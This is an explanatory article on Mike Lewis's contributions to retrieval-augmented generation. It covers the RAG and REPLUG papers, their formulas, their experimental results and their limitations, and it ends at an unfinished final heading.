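# Mike Lewis's work on retrieval-augmented generation: RAG and REPLUG

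## Mike Lewis and the idea of giving a language model documents to read

Retrieval-augmented generation is a method in which a program searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to a request and gives them to a language model to use as it writes. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. On its own, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, but with retrieval it can also use documents added to the collection since then.

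The method takes its name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, by Patrick Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who called their models RAG. Mike Lewis is one of the paper's twelve authors, most of whom were at Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta. He also co-wrote *REPLUG* (2023) with Shi, Min and five others. *REPLUG* adds retrieval to black-box models, meaning models whose outputs users can see but whose weights and internal states nobody outside the company can inspect or change.

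### Two researchers named Lewis

Mike Lewis did his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh under Mark Steedman. His thesis was on combining logical approaches to meaning with distributional ones, which infer what a word means from the words around it. According to an undated Facebook AI profile, he also has a master's degree from Oxford and was a postdoc at the University of Washington with Luke Zettlemoyer, who has remained a frequent coauthor. At Facebook (later Meta), he worked on the pretrained language models BART and RoBERTa and on Cicero, an agent that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy.

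By 2024 his main job was pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. The announcement of a talk he gave at a machine-learning workshop that year, *Bridging the Gap Between Pre-training Data and Alignment*, lists him as pre-training lead for Llama 3, one of Meta's openly released models. A Georgia Tech seminar page for *Lessons from Pre-training Llama 3* (2024), last edited in November of that year, describes him as leading pre-training research for the Llama models generally. He may not still hold that role. The bibliography site csauthors.net lists papers under his name up to October 2025.

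Mike Lewis and Patrick Lewis, the first author of the RAG paper, are different people. In 2020 Patrick Lewis was at both Facebook AI Research and University College London, with support from Facebook's doctoral programme. The ACL Anthology, the standard archive of computational linguistics papers, has separate pages for the two men. They are easy to confuse in citations because "Lewis et al." can mean either. In the REPLUG paper, "Lewis et al., 2020" refers to Patrick Lewis's RAG paper, but in a paper about BART it would usually refer to Mike Lewis.

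### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in a store

Researchers in 2020 already knew that a language model picks up a good deal of factual knowledge by learning to predict text. This knowledge is stored in the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and Patrick Lewis and colleagues call it parametric memory. They gave BART the opening of a sentence that broke off after "The Sun", with no document to consult, and BART used the knowledge in its weights to complete the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*.

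"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" lists three drawbacks of storing knowledge in a model's weights. First, the knowledge is hard to revise or extend. Each weight affects many predictions, and there is no labelled entry for, say, the president of Peru that an editor could overwrite, so the usual remedy when the world changes is more training. Second, readers have little to check, because the model keeps no record of where the content of a sentence came from. Third, the model may hallucinate, which means writing fluent text that is false or unsupported by the available sources. This can happen because the model picks the next token in the same way whether or not training left anything reliable in the weights.

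Non-parametric memory is a store of text outside the model's weights. In RAG it is a copy of Wikipedia, cut into short passages. Because the store is ordinary text, a person can read the passages the model received and edit them to change what it receives next time, without changing the model itself.

This addresses the first drawback more fully than the other two. A document store can contain errors, and the RAG paper acknowledges that Wikipedia, or any other source, will probably never be entirely factual. The model also retains the knowledge in its weights when it gets a document to read, so a retrieved passage shows what the model could have used but doesn't establish that the model used it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear when their own system, REPLUG, relies on retrieved knowledge and when it relies on knowledge in the model's weights.

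Researchers had built models with an external memory before 2020, but they trained the earlier designs, such as memory networks, from scratch for particular tasks. Two more recent systems, ORQA and REALM, combined a pretrained language model with a retriever, the component that picks documents for a given input. Researchers had tried both only on extractive question answering, in which the answer is a span copied from a document. It was still unclear whether the same arrangement would help a model that writes freely.

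### How a retriever finds a passage

Older search methods compare words. BM25, which is still a common baseline, ranks a passage by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It works well when the query and passage share distinctive names. It does less well with a question about who "runs" a company if the relevant passage uses only the term "chief executive".

A dense retriever compares vectors instead. A vector here is a list of several hundred numbers, and a neural network called an encoder computes one for each passage in the store. The collected vectors form the index. When a query arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector of the same length, and the retriever looks for the passages whose vectors match it best. RAG's retriever, which came from an earlier system called Dense Passage Retriever, uses one encoder for passages and another for queries. If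 $\mathbf{d}(z)$ is the vector of passage $z$ and $\mathbf{q}(x)$ the vector of query $x$, the probability it gives to the passage is

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right).$$

The expression in the brackets is the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose each vector had only two numbers. A query at (0.9, 0.1) has an inner product of 0.74 with a passage at (0.8, 0.2) and of 0.18 with a passage at (0.1, 0.9). Exponentiating these two values and scaling them to add up to one gives the first passage about 64 per cent of the probability and the second about 36 per cent.

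REPLUG uses a similar measure, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which depends on their directions but not their lengths. It also uses the same encoder for queries and documents.

Comparing a query with every one of millions of passages would be slow, so both systems use FAISS, a software library for searching large sets of vectors. RAG uses it with an approximate method that gives up a little accuracy for a large gain in speed. The passage vectors do not depend on the query, so the systems can compute them in advance and store them in the index. Retraining the encoder that made the vectors puts them out of date and requires computing the whole index again.

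Whether a nearby passage is relevant depends on how the developers trained the encoders. Dense Passage Retriever was trained on questions paired with passages that contain their answers, so that each question would end up close to its passage. A false passage on the right subject can still be as close to the query as a correct one.

### BART and kNN-LM

Two earlier papers by Mike Lewis lead into this work, one on generating text and the other on looking up information.

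Lewis is the first author of the 2019 BART paper. BART is a sequence-to-sequence model, in which an encoder reads an input text and a decoder writes an output text from left to right. The developers trained it to reconstruct passages they had corrupted. They tried several kinds of corruption, including deleting tokens and rotating a document so that it starts in the middle. The final recipe shuffles the order of the sentences and replaces stretches of text with a single blank each, so the model must work out how much text is missing as well as what it said.

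A model trained in this way can take any text as input and write any text as output, which makes it convenient for retrieval. RAG uses a version of BART with about 400 million parameters as its generator, the component that writes the output. BART needed no redesign to use documents. RAG joins each retrieved passage to the question, gives BART the combined text, and trains it further on examples.

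The other paper is *Generalization through Memorization* (2020), by Urvashi Khandelwal, Omer Levy, Dan Jurafsky, Luke Zettlemoyer and Mike Lewis, who is the last author. It introduced kNN-LM, short for "nearest neighbour language model". Here the store holds a record of single moments in a text. The researchers run a trained language model over a corpus, and at each position they save two things: the vector by which the model internally represents the words so far, and the token that actually came next. When the model later has to continue a new text $x$, the system computes the vector $f(x)$ for it, finds the saved vectors $k_i$ that lie closest, and lets the tokens $v_i$ that followed them vote:

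$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{(k_i, v_i) \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbf{1}[v_i = y]\, \exp\left(-\mathrm{dist}(k_i, f(x))\right).$$

$\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbours found, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[v_i = y]$ equals one when the saved token is the candidate $y$ and zero otherwise. Closer neighbours count for more. The system then mixes this vote with the model's own prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x).$$

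With $\lambda$ at 0.25, a token with a probability of 0.2 from the model and 0.8 from the neighbours gets a combined probability of 0.35. The effect should be largest for rare facts and names, which may appear too few times in the training data for the model to store well but which a search can still find.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested this on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, so lower is better. Using the neighbours lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training, and adding a cache of recently seen text lowered it to 15.79. The result is striking because the neighbours came from text the model had already been trained on. In another experiment, a model trained on 100 million tokens and given a store of three billion did better than a model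 trained on all three billion.

These results measure how well the model predicts text, not whether the text is true. kNN-LM retrieves tokens and uses them to adjust probabilities, whereas RAG retrieves passages that the generator reads. kNN-LM also needs the model's internal vectors to build and search its store. Shi and colleagues give this as the reason it cannot work with a model such as GPT-3, which its owner offered only as an online service. REPLUG removes this limitation of kNN-LM, which Mike Lewis had helped devise three years earlier.

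### Evidence of his part in the two papers

Mike Lewis is listed eighth of twelve authors on the RAG paper and sixth of eight on REPLUG. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, and supervising researchers tend to come last. A middle position can reflect anything from months of experiments to well-timed advice. REPLUG's first author, Weijia Shi of the University of Washington, did the work during an internship at Meta AI. REPLUG kept the same author order when it was published at a computational linguistics conference in 2024, according to the ACL Anthology.

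Neither preprint includes the statement of author contributions that many scientific journals require. The RAG paper's acknowledgements thank outside colleagues and name the funding of two authors, and the only such note in REPLUG concerns Shi's internship. Mike Lewis's contribution has to be inferred, mostly from what the two systems borrow.

RAG uses BART, and Mike Lewis is the first author of the BART paper. His earlier work therefore supplied a main component of RAG, but he may not have been the one who chose to include it. Naman Goyal was also an author of both papers, and RAG notes that any encoder-decoder model could have been used. REPLUG credits a 2022 paper by Devendra Singh Sachan and others as the inspiration for how it trains its retriever. Mike Lewis is the second of that paper's six authors.

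Mike Lewis and Wen-tau Yih are the only two people who co-wrote both RAG and REPLUG. Yih also co-wrote Dense Passage Retriever, from which RAG took its retriever. Each may have brought to RAG the part he knew best, though this is a guess based on the author lists.

Mike Lewis has had a lasting interest in retrieval. He is a coauthor of FActScore, which measures how much of a long answer a reliable source supports, and of context-aware decoding, which pushes a model to follow the text it is given. The bibliography dblp also lists him on RA-DIT, a 2024 paper on retrieval-augmented instruction tuning.

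The speaker biography for Lewis's 2023 Stanford seminar, *Towards Pretraining Language Models on Extremely Long Sequences*, lists retrieval augmentation among his research interests and gives kNN-LM and RAG as examples. His 2024 Georgia Tech biography does the same. Neither mentions REPLUG. Speakers commonly write their own biographies, so he was probably content to be associated with RAG. The talks were about pre-training, though, and the biographies don't show which of RAG's ideas or experiments were his.

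## The 2020 RAG paper: how it works and what it showed

Given a question, RAG looks up a few passages of Wikipedia, runs BART on the question together with each passage, and combines the results, giving more weight to the passages that match the question best. Most of the parts already existed in 2020. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, found the combination neat but not strikingly novel, and supported acceptance because of the strong results and possible practical use.

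### From a question to a handful of passages

RAG took its retriever and its store of text from Dense Passage Retriever. For *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) downloaded a copy of English Wikipedia from 20 December 2018. They removed tables, lists and infoboxes (the summary panels beside many articles) and cut the remaining text into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each headed by the title of its article.

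The retriever's two encoders are versions of BERT, a language model designed for reading text, and each turns its input into a vector of 768 numbers. Karpukhin and colleagues trained them on batches of 128 questions with their relevant passages, using the passages for the other 127 questions as wrong answers for each question. They also gave each question an extra wrong answer, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. Adding these passages raised the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages from 55.8 to 65.8 per cent on the development set of Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers marked in Wikipedia.

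RAG retrieves five or ten passages per question during training and up to 50 during testing. BART processes each passage separately, so RAG can combine sources only afterwards, by combining the output probabilities from each passage.

### Two ways of combining the passages

Patrick Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In both formulas below, $x$ is the question, $y$ is an output of $N$ tokens, $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is the weight the retriever gives to passage $z$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability BART gives to the next token after reading that passage and the tokens written so far. RAG-Sequence assumes that a single passage lies behind the whole output:

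$$p_{\text{RAG-Sequence}}(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1}).$$

RAG-Token allows a different passage to lie behind each token:

$$p_{\text{RAG-Token}}(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1}).$$

The only difference is the order of the sum and the product. Suppose the retriever finds two documents and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the answer has two tokens. BART gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the first document and 0.2 and 0.8 with the second, so each document supports one half of the answer.

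RAG-Sequence first multiplies the token probabilities for each document, which gives 0.09 and 0.16, and then takes the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.118. RAG-Token first averages across documents at each position. The first token gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 and the second gets 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, and their product is 0.236. RAG-Token's score is about twice as high because each token can draw on the document that supports it.

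RAG-Token has no such advantage when one document contains the whole answer. If both tokens had a probability of 0.9 given the first document and 0.1 given the second, RAG-Sequence would score the answer at 0.49 and RAG-Token at 0.34.

In one example from the paper, RAG-Token was given the input "Hemingway" and asked for a quiz clue. It produced one that named two of his novels, *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. One of the five retrieved documents mentioned the first title and another mentioned the second. Patrick Lewis and colleagues calculated how much each document contributed to each token, and found that the document mentioning a title contributed most at the start of that title. After the title's first token, the contributions evened out, because BART could finish the title from its weights whichever document it had read.

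The two versions also generate text differently. RAG-Token computes one combined probability for each possible next token, so it can use standard beam search, which extends several promising partial outputs at once. RAG-Sequence needs a separate beam search for each document, and an answer found with one document may be missing from the search for another. A thorough method scores the answer with that other document too, while a faster method treats the missing probability as zero. The researchers used the thorough method for short answers and the fast one for longer text.

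*NeurIPS Rebuttal for "Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks"* presents RAG-Token as new and acknowledges that RAG-Sequence resembles the earlier system REALM.

### Training without labelled passages

The training examples for RAG are pairs of inputs and correct outputs, with no indication of which passage to retrieve. Training adjusts the system to make the correct output more probable, by minimising $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over all the pairs. The retriever learns from this because its weights are part of the formula. If $s_z$ is the inner product of the question's vector with that of passage $z$, then for RAG-Sequence

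$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial s_z} = p(z \mid x, y) - p(z \mid x).$$

The first term is the passage's share of the answer's total probability, and the second is the weight the passage had before the answer was taken into account. In the example above, the second document started with a weight of 0.40 but contributed 0.064 of the 0.118 total, or 54 per cent. Training would therefore raise its score and lower the first document's.

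Training changes only the query encoder and BART. Patrick Lewis and colleagues froze the document encoder because updating it would have meant periodically recomputing 21 million vectors. RAG has 626 million parameters outside the index, including the frozen encoder, and training changes about 516 million of them. These include BART's weights, so only people who can modify the generator can train RAG this way, a requirement REPLUG later removed.

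Training the query encoder raised RAG-Sequence's score on the Natural Questions development set from 41.2, with the whole retriever frozen, to 44.0. Replacing the retriever with BM25 lowered the score to 31.8. But BM25 did slightly better than the trained retriever on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, perhaps because its claims are full of names.

The effect of freezing the document encoder on performance is less clear. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for an experiment to justify it. The rebuttal called this outside the paper's scope and conceded that training the document encoder might bring gains but would require much more computation. *Fine-tune the Entire RAG Architecture (including DPR retriever) for Question-Answering*, a 2021 follow-up, pointed out that the case for freezing rested mainly on Wikipedia-like datasets. *Improving the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)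 Models* (2022) described a version that trains every component and rebuilds the index in the background.

There is some evidence that rebuilding the index during training helps. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) reports that rebuilding it every 100 steps improved every measure on a conversational question-answering dataset, for RAG as well as for newer methods. With intervals of 2,000 to 5,000 steps, the gains were marginal. That store had only 68,000 passages, and a rebuild took under two minutes. The original RAG store is about 300 times larger, so rebuilding it frequently would have required a lot of computation in 2020.

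### Accuracy on factual questions

RAG-Sequence answered 44.5 per cent of the Natural Questions test set correctly, and RAG-Token 44.1 per cent. These are exact-match scores, which count an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation. The main comparison without retrieval was T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) had trained to answer from its weights alone for *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* It scored 34.5 per cent. RAG-Sequence beat it by ten points with about one eighteenth of the parameters, although it needed a very large index.

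RAG's margin over other systems with retrieval was smaller. Dense Passage Retriever, paired with a reader that copies answers from passages, had scored 41.5 on Natural Questions, and it beat RAG by 57.9 to 56.8 on the standard TriviaQA test set. RAG's retriever also started with an advantage because it had already been trained on questions and passages from both datasets.

The Natural Questions result was a record, but only briefly. By August 2020 a system called Fusion-in-Decoder, which lets the generator attend to 100 passages together, had reached 51.4. Current models are far stronger, so the scores are now useful mainly for comparing systems from 2020.

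That August, Patrick Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) made the comparison more informative with *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*. They found that about a third of the Natural Questions test questions were near-copies of training questions, so a model could answer them from memory. They therefore scored several systems separately on repeated questions, new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and questions whose answers had not.

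| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | Unfamiliar answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| T5-11B, no retrieval, extra pre-training | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

BART without retrieval is the fairest baseline because RAG uses the same generator. Retrieval added only 3 points on repeated questions but 24 on questions with unfamiliar answers, where BART alone got almost nothing right. This is better evidence for retrieval than the headline score, because the gain was largest where memorised answers don't help. RAG still got three quarters of the questions with unfamiliar answers wrong.

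### The evidence on factuality

A correct short answer is a limited test of factuality, so Patrick Lewis and colleagues also had people judge longer outputs. They gave the models a subject and had them generate a clue in the style of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants hear a statement and name its subject. For "Washington", BART generated a clue falsely claiming that this state has the most counties in the US, while RAG-Token's clue described it as the only state named after a president.

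The judges compared 452 pairs of clues, one from BART and one from RAG-Token, without knowing which was which. The researchers randomised the order, encouraged the judges to look things up online, and dropped two judges who did badly on test items. The judges found RAG's clue more factual in 42.7 per cent of pairs and BART's in 7.1 per cent, a gap too large to put down to chance. They also found RAG's clue more specific in 37.4 per cent of pairs and BART's in 16.8 per cent.

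The paper's text and table don't match on the remaining pairs. According to the text, both clues were factual in a further 17 per cent of cases, but the table has 11.7 per cent for "both good" and 17.7 per cent for "both poor". The text probably takes its number from the wrong row. The mistake doesn't affect RAG's lead over BART, but it makes both models look more reliable than they were. If the table is right, the judges rejected both clues in more than one pair in six. They reached no majority in another 20.8 per cent.

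The comparison also doesn't show how often RAG makes errors, because a clue can be more factual than the one it is compared with and still contain an error. The judges checked whether trusted sources supported a clue, not whether the retrieved passages did, so a true statement from BART's weights would have counted in RAG's favour as much as one from Wikipedia.

The paper's explicit claim about hallucination, which concerns a set of search-engine questions with full-sentence answers called MS-MARCO, has weaker support. Patrick Lewis and colleagues write that "qualitatively" RAG hallucinated less than BART and was factually correct more often, and they print a few examples. In one, BART's definition of the middle ear placed it "between the middle ear and the nose", while RAG-Sequence's correctly included the tympanic cavity and the three ossicles. They don't count hallucinations for either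 model. RAG-Sequence scored 2.6 points higher than BART, but the scores measure overlap in wording with a reference answer, so a false answer can still score well.

Some MS-MARCO questions, such as one about the weather in Volcano, California, can't be answered from Wikipedia. The researchers note that RAG can fall back on its parametric memory for these questions. Hallucination is a particular risk in such cases, but the researchers did not examine them separately.

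In FEVER, a model labels each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from Wikipedia. RAG labelled 72.5 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 64.0 per cent for BART. The best specialised system, which had been trained on which evidence to retrieve, reached 76.8 per cent. In 71 per cent of cases, RAG's top passage came from an article that FEVER's annotators had marked as evidence. These results are good evidence that retrieval helps a model check claims, but FEVER doesn't test whether it helps a model write them.

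The experiments suggest that retrieval made this generator more factual on short outputs. They did not establish the broader claim that retrieval reduces hallucination, which later studies addressed.

### Changing what the model knows

To test whether RAG could be updated without retraining, Patrick Lewis and colleagues built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. They listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between then and December 2018, and asked the model who held each one, using the same template for every question (for example, "Who is the President of Peru?"). The model's weights stayed the same.

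| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Only the index changed, so it must account for the difference. With only 82 questions, each of the higher figures is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but the gap between 68 and 4 per cent is much larger than that. The 12 per cent may arise because a 2018 encyclopedia still mentions people who held office in 2016, whereas a 2016 one rarely identifies their successors.

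The frozen document encoder keeps the swap simple. The query encoder learned to place questions near the vectors that this document encoder produces for relevant passages. If the same document encoder processes the new passages, their vectors fit the existing query encoder, and neither encoder needs more training. Freezing the document encoder also lets versions of RAG fine-tuned for different tasks share one index. A retrained document encoder could still process a new copy of Wikipedia after its training, but each version would then need its own set of 21 million vectors.

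Replacing the whole index still takes some computing. Karpukhin and colleagues needed about 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to compute the vectors for 21 million passages, and another 8.5 hours on one server to build the index. But building a keyword index for BM25 took only about 30 minutes.

The experiment was an easy case in several ways. It replaced the whole encyclopedia, so the old and new facts came from separate, fairly consistent snapshots. Someone maintaining a real document store would more often correct one article while other pages still repeated the old fact, and the retriever might then return both versions. Every question followed one template and had a name as its answer. The researchers did not test indirect questions that depend on who holds an office, or check whether the swap changed answers that should have stayed the same.

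BART's weights may also have held little knowledge that could conflict with the retrieved passages. Without retrieval, BART could answer almost none of the Natural Questions whose answers it had not seen in fine-tuning. A larger model that had learned the 2016 leaders more reliably might be less likely to follow a passage that names someone else. Even with the right index, RAG got about three in ten of these simple questions about leaders wrong.

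### When retrieval fails

For Natural Questions, Patrick Lewis and colleagues separately examined cases where no retrieved document contained the correct answer. RAG was still right 11.8 per cent of the time, whereas a system that copies its answer from a document would score zero. The researchers present this as an advantage of generating text. Some of these answers may have come from clues in the documents, but the generator evidently also drew on its weights, and a reader checking such an answer would find no retrieved passage that states it.

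The researchers tried adding an empty "null document" to the retrieved set, which the model could weight more heavily when a search found nothing useful. They tested three versions, saw no improvement, and left it out. On MS-MARCO, they noticed that RAG had learned to retrieve one particular set of documents whenever a question was unlikely to benefit from retrieval, which may have served the same purpose.

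In early experiments on some tasks, such as story writing, the retriever learned to return the same documents whatever the input. BART then learned to ignore them, and RAG performed no better than BART alone. Patrick Lewis and colleagues call this retrieval collapse. They suggest it may happen because stories depend less on specific facts, or because long outputs give the retriever a weaker training signal. The gradient above is consistent with both explanations. If every passage makes the correct output equally probable, each passage's share of the credit equals the weight it already had, so the difference is zero and the retriever learns nothing.

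Retrieval can also work as intended and return a passage that is factually wrong. Most of the paper's tests would not detect this kind of error. The reference answers in Natural Questions and the labels in FEVER are both based on Wikipedia, so a model that repeated a Wikipedia mistake could be marked correct. The Jeopardy judges could consult other sources, but the paper does not report how many of the errors they found came from the retrieved text.

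## REPLUG: adding retrieval to a model that cannot be changed

RAG needs a generator whose weights developers can access and afford to train. By early 2023, many of the strongest language models did not meet one or both of these conditions. OpenAI offered GPT-3 and Codex, a related model for writing code, only through an online interface. Open models of the same size were almost as hard to adapt. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that fine-tuning BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, takes 72 graphics processors at about $15,000 each, or more than $1 million of hardware.

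Other retrieval systems of the time had the same limitation. Atlas fine-tuned the language model together with its retriever, and RETRO changed the model's architecture and trained it from scratch. REPLUG, short for "retrieve and plug", leaves the language model unchanged and changes only its input. A second version, REPLUG LSR, also trains the retriever.

### One pass for each document

REPLUG uses Contriever, a ready-made dense retriever whose developers trained it without labelled pairs of questions and passages. In most of the experiments it fetched ten documents for each input. REPLUG puts each document in front of its own copy of the input and runs the language model separately on every copy. Each pass gives a probability for every possible next token, and REPLUG takes a weighted average:

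$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}') = \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}'} \lambda(d, x)\, p(y \mid d \circ x), \qquad \lambda(d, x) \propto \exp\left(s(d,x)\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}'$ is the set of retrieved documents, $d \circ x$ is document $d$ followed by the input $x$, and $s(d,x)$ is the cosine similarity between $d$ and $x$. REPLUG scales the weights $\lambda$ so that they add up to one. After choosing a token, the system adds it to every copy of the input and repeats the calculation for the next token.

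This has the same form as RAG-Token, which also averages over documents at each token. The weight $\lambda(d,x)$ replaces RAG's retriever probability, and the frozen language model replaces the fine-tuned BART. REPLUG showed that the formula still helps when the generator has not been trained to use retrieved text.

Suppose REPLUG retrieves two documents with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, which give them weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.7 after reading the first document and 0.2 after reading the second, the weighted average is 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.475. Equal weights would have given 0.45, so weighting the documents by similarity made very little difference.

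The weights are nearly equal because a cosine can only lie between −1 and 1. With ten documents, one at 0.8 and the rest at 0.6, the best match gets about 12 per cent of the weight, compared with 10 per cent if all were weighted equally. RAG's inner products have no such limit, so RAG can give nearly all the weight to one passage. REPLUG works more like a vote, in which a correct token that only one document supports can win only if the model's passes over the other documents spread their probability over different wrong tokens.

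Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, tested REPLUG and other retrieval methods with Llama-3.1-8B on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. REPLUG averaged 61.5 per cent correct, close to the 62.9 per cent of a basic retrieval pipeline and well above the 46.4 per cent of the model alone. They also measured uncertainty by counting how many answer options a system had to keep to include the right one about nine times in ten. By this measure REPLUG's answers were more uncertain, needing 3.4 options on average, compared with 2.9 for the model alone and 2.4 for the basic pipeline.

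Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, which makes REPLUG depend less on any one passage but lets disagreements between passages show up in the result. On a set of health questions, they found that REPLUG did comparatively well when the model already knew the answer and comparatively badly when it didn't, which is a drawback for a method meant to supply missing knowledge.

### Why not put all the documents in one prompt?

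It would be simpler to put all the documents before the input and run the model once. Shi and colleagues rejected this because a model's context window limits how much text it can read at a time, and the windows of the day had room for few documents. With a separate pass for each document, the window no longer limits the number of documents.

Lewis and his coauthors also argue that separate passes require no more computation than one long prompt. This is partly right, because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones and shorter texts need fewer comparisons. But every pass also processes the input again. With ten documents of 128 tokens and an input of 128 tokens, one long prompt contains 1,408 tokens, while REPLUG's ten prompts contain 2,560. The difference grows with the length of the input, which in the question-answering tests included 16 worked examples.

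Another drawback of separate passes is that, as in RAG, the model never processes two documents together. It therefore can't compare them directly or combine a fact from one with a fact from another, except through the tokens it has already generated.

### Training the retriever with the language model's help

Contriever retrieves text similar to the input, which may not be the text that helps the model most. REPLUG LSR, for "LM-Supervised Retrieval", uses a language model's predictions to correct this. Shi and colleagues took 800,000 stretches of 256 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code, academic papers and other text. They used the first half of each stretch as the input $x$ and the second half as the true continuation $y$. For each input, they retrieved 20 documents from a store of 36 million and measured how much each one helped GPT-3 Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model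 with 6.7 billion parameters, predict the continuation.

This gives two distributions over the same 20 documents, one for the retriever's current preferences and one for the language model's:

$$P_R(d \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{s(d,x)}{\gamma}\right), \qquad Q(d \mid x, y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{P_{LM}(y \mid d,x)}{\beta}\right).$$

The constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$, both 0.1, sharpen the differences between documents. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, averaged over a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of inputs:

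$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{d} P_R(d \mid x) \log \frac{P_R(d \mid x)}{Q(d \mid x, y)}.$$

The loss is zero when the retriever and the language model give the documents the same probabilities. The two documents from before have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, so at this sharper setting the retriever gives them probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent. If the language model scores them 0.2 and 0.3, those scores convert to probabilities of 27 and 73 per cent, and the loss is about 0.83. Training would lower the first document's similarity and raise the second's.

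The formula for $Q$ can't be exactly what the program computed. The probability of an exact run of 128 tokens is practically zero whichever document is placed before it, so every exponential would be about one and all the documents would get nearly the same score. The paper describes the goal in terms of perplexity, which averages over tokens, and the researchers presumably used a similar measure.

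Training changes only the retriever's weights, including those of the encoder that produces the document vectors, so the researchers rebuilt the index every 3,000 steps of a 25,000-step run. RAG didn't need this because its document encoder was frozen.

Training the retriever requires many scores from the language model but no access to its weights. With 64 inputs per step and 20 documents per input, the run used up to 32 million scores. Using Curie kept this manageable, and the resulting retriever also helped Codex and the largest GPT-3 model, though neither was used to train it.

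### ART, the method behind it

The idea of using a frozen model to score the retriever's choices came from ART, a method introduced in an earlier paper that Mike Lewis co-wrote, *Questions Are All You Need to Train a Dense Passage Retriever* (Sachan et al., 2022). ART was designed to train a retriever from questions alone, without answers or labelled passages. It retrieves 32 passages for a question, gives each one to a frozen language model with an instruction to write a question based on it, and measures the probability the model assigns to the original question. For example, a question about where the Bowling Hall of Fame is located gets a higher probability with a passage about its location than with one about a song called "Hall of Fame".

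Like REPLUG LSR, ART turns the scores into a distribution over passages, and training reduces the KL divergence between that distribution and the retriever's. ART updates both of its encoders and recomputes the passage vectors every 500 steps. The main change in REPLUG LSR is that the language model scores the text that comes next instead of the question. Any document can supply such text, so REPLUG LSR doesn't need a collection of questions.

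The two papers also use opposite directions of the divergence. ART's version penalises the retriever most for assigning low probability to a passage that the language model scores highly. REPLUG's penalises it most for assigning high probability to a document that the language model scores poorly, and less for missing a useful one.

On Natural Questions, ART found a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 81.6 per cent of test questions, compared with 78.4 per cent for Dense Passage Retriever, which had learned from labelled passages. ART was worse at ranking the right passage first. With larger versions of both on the development set, ART's top passage contained the answer 37.6 per cent of the time and Dense Passage Retriever's 50.1 per cent. This weakness matters less to a system that reads ten documents and weights them almost equally.

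REPLUG's variant has less support. *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared several ways of training a retriever and found that, across different generators, REPLUG's gave the worst answers on kinds of questions outside the training data. Training on human labels or on labels written by a language model worked better.

### How the two designs differ

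| | RAG (2020) | REPLUG (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | BART, fine-tuned for each task | Any language model that returns probabilities, frozen |
| Retriever | Dense Passage Retriever, with separate encoders for questions and passages | Contriever, with one encoder for both |
| Document weights | From inner products, can be very uneven | From cosines, always fairly even |
| Retriever training | Through the probability of the correct output, together with BART | None, or to match a frozen model's preferences (LSR) |
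| Index during training | Fixed | Rebuilt every 3,000 steps (LSR) |

### What retrieval added

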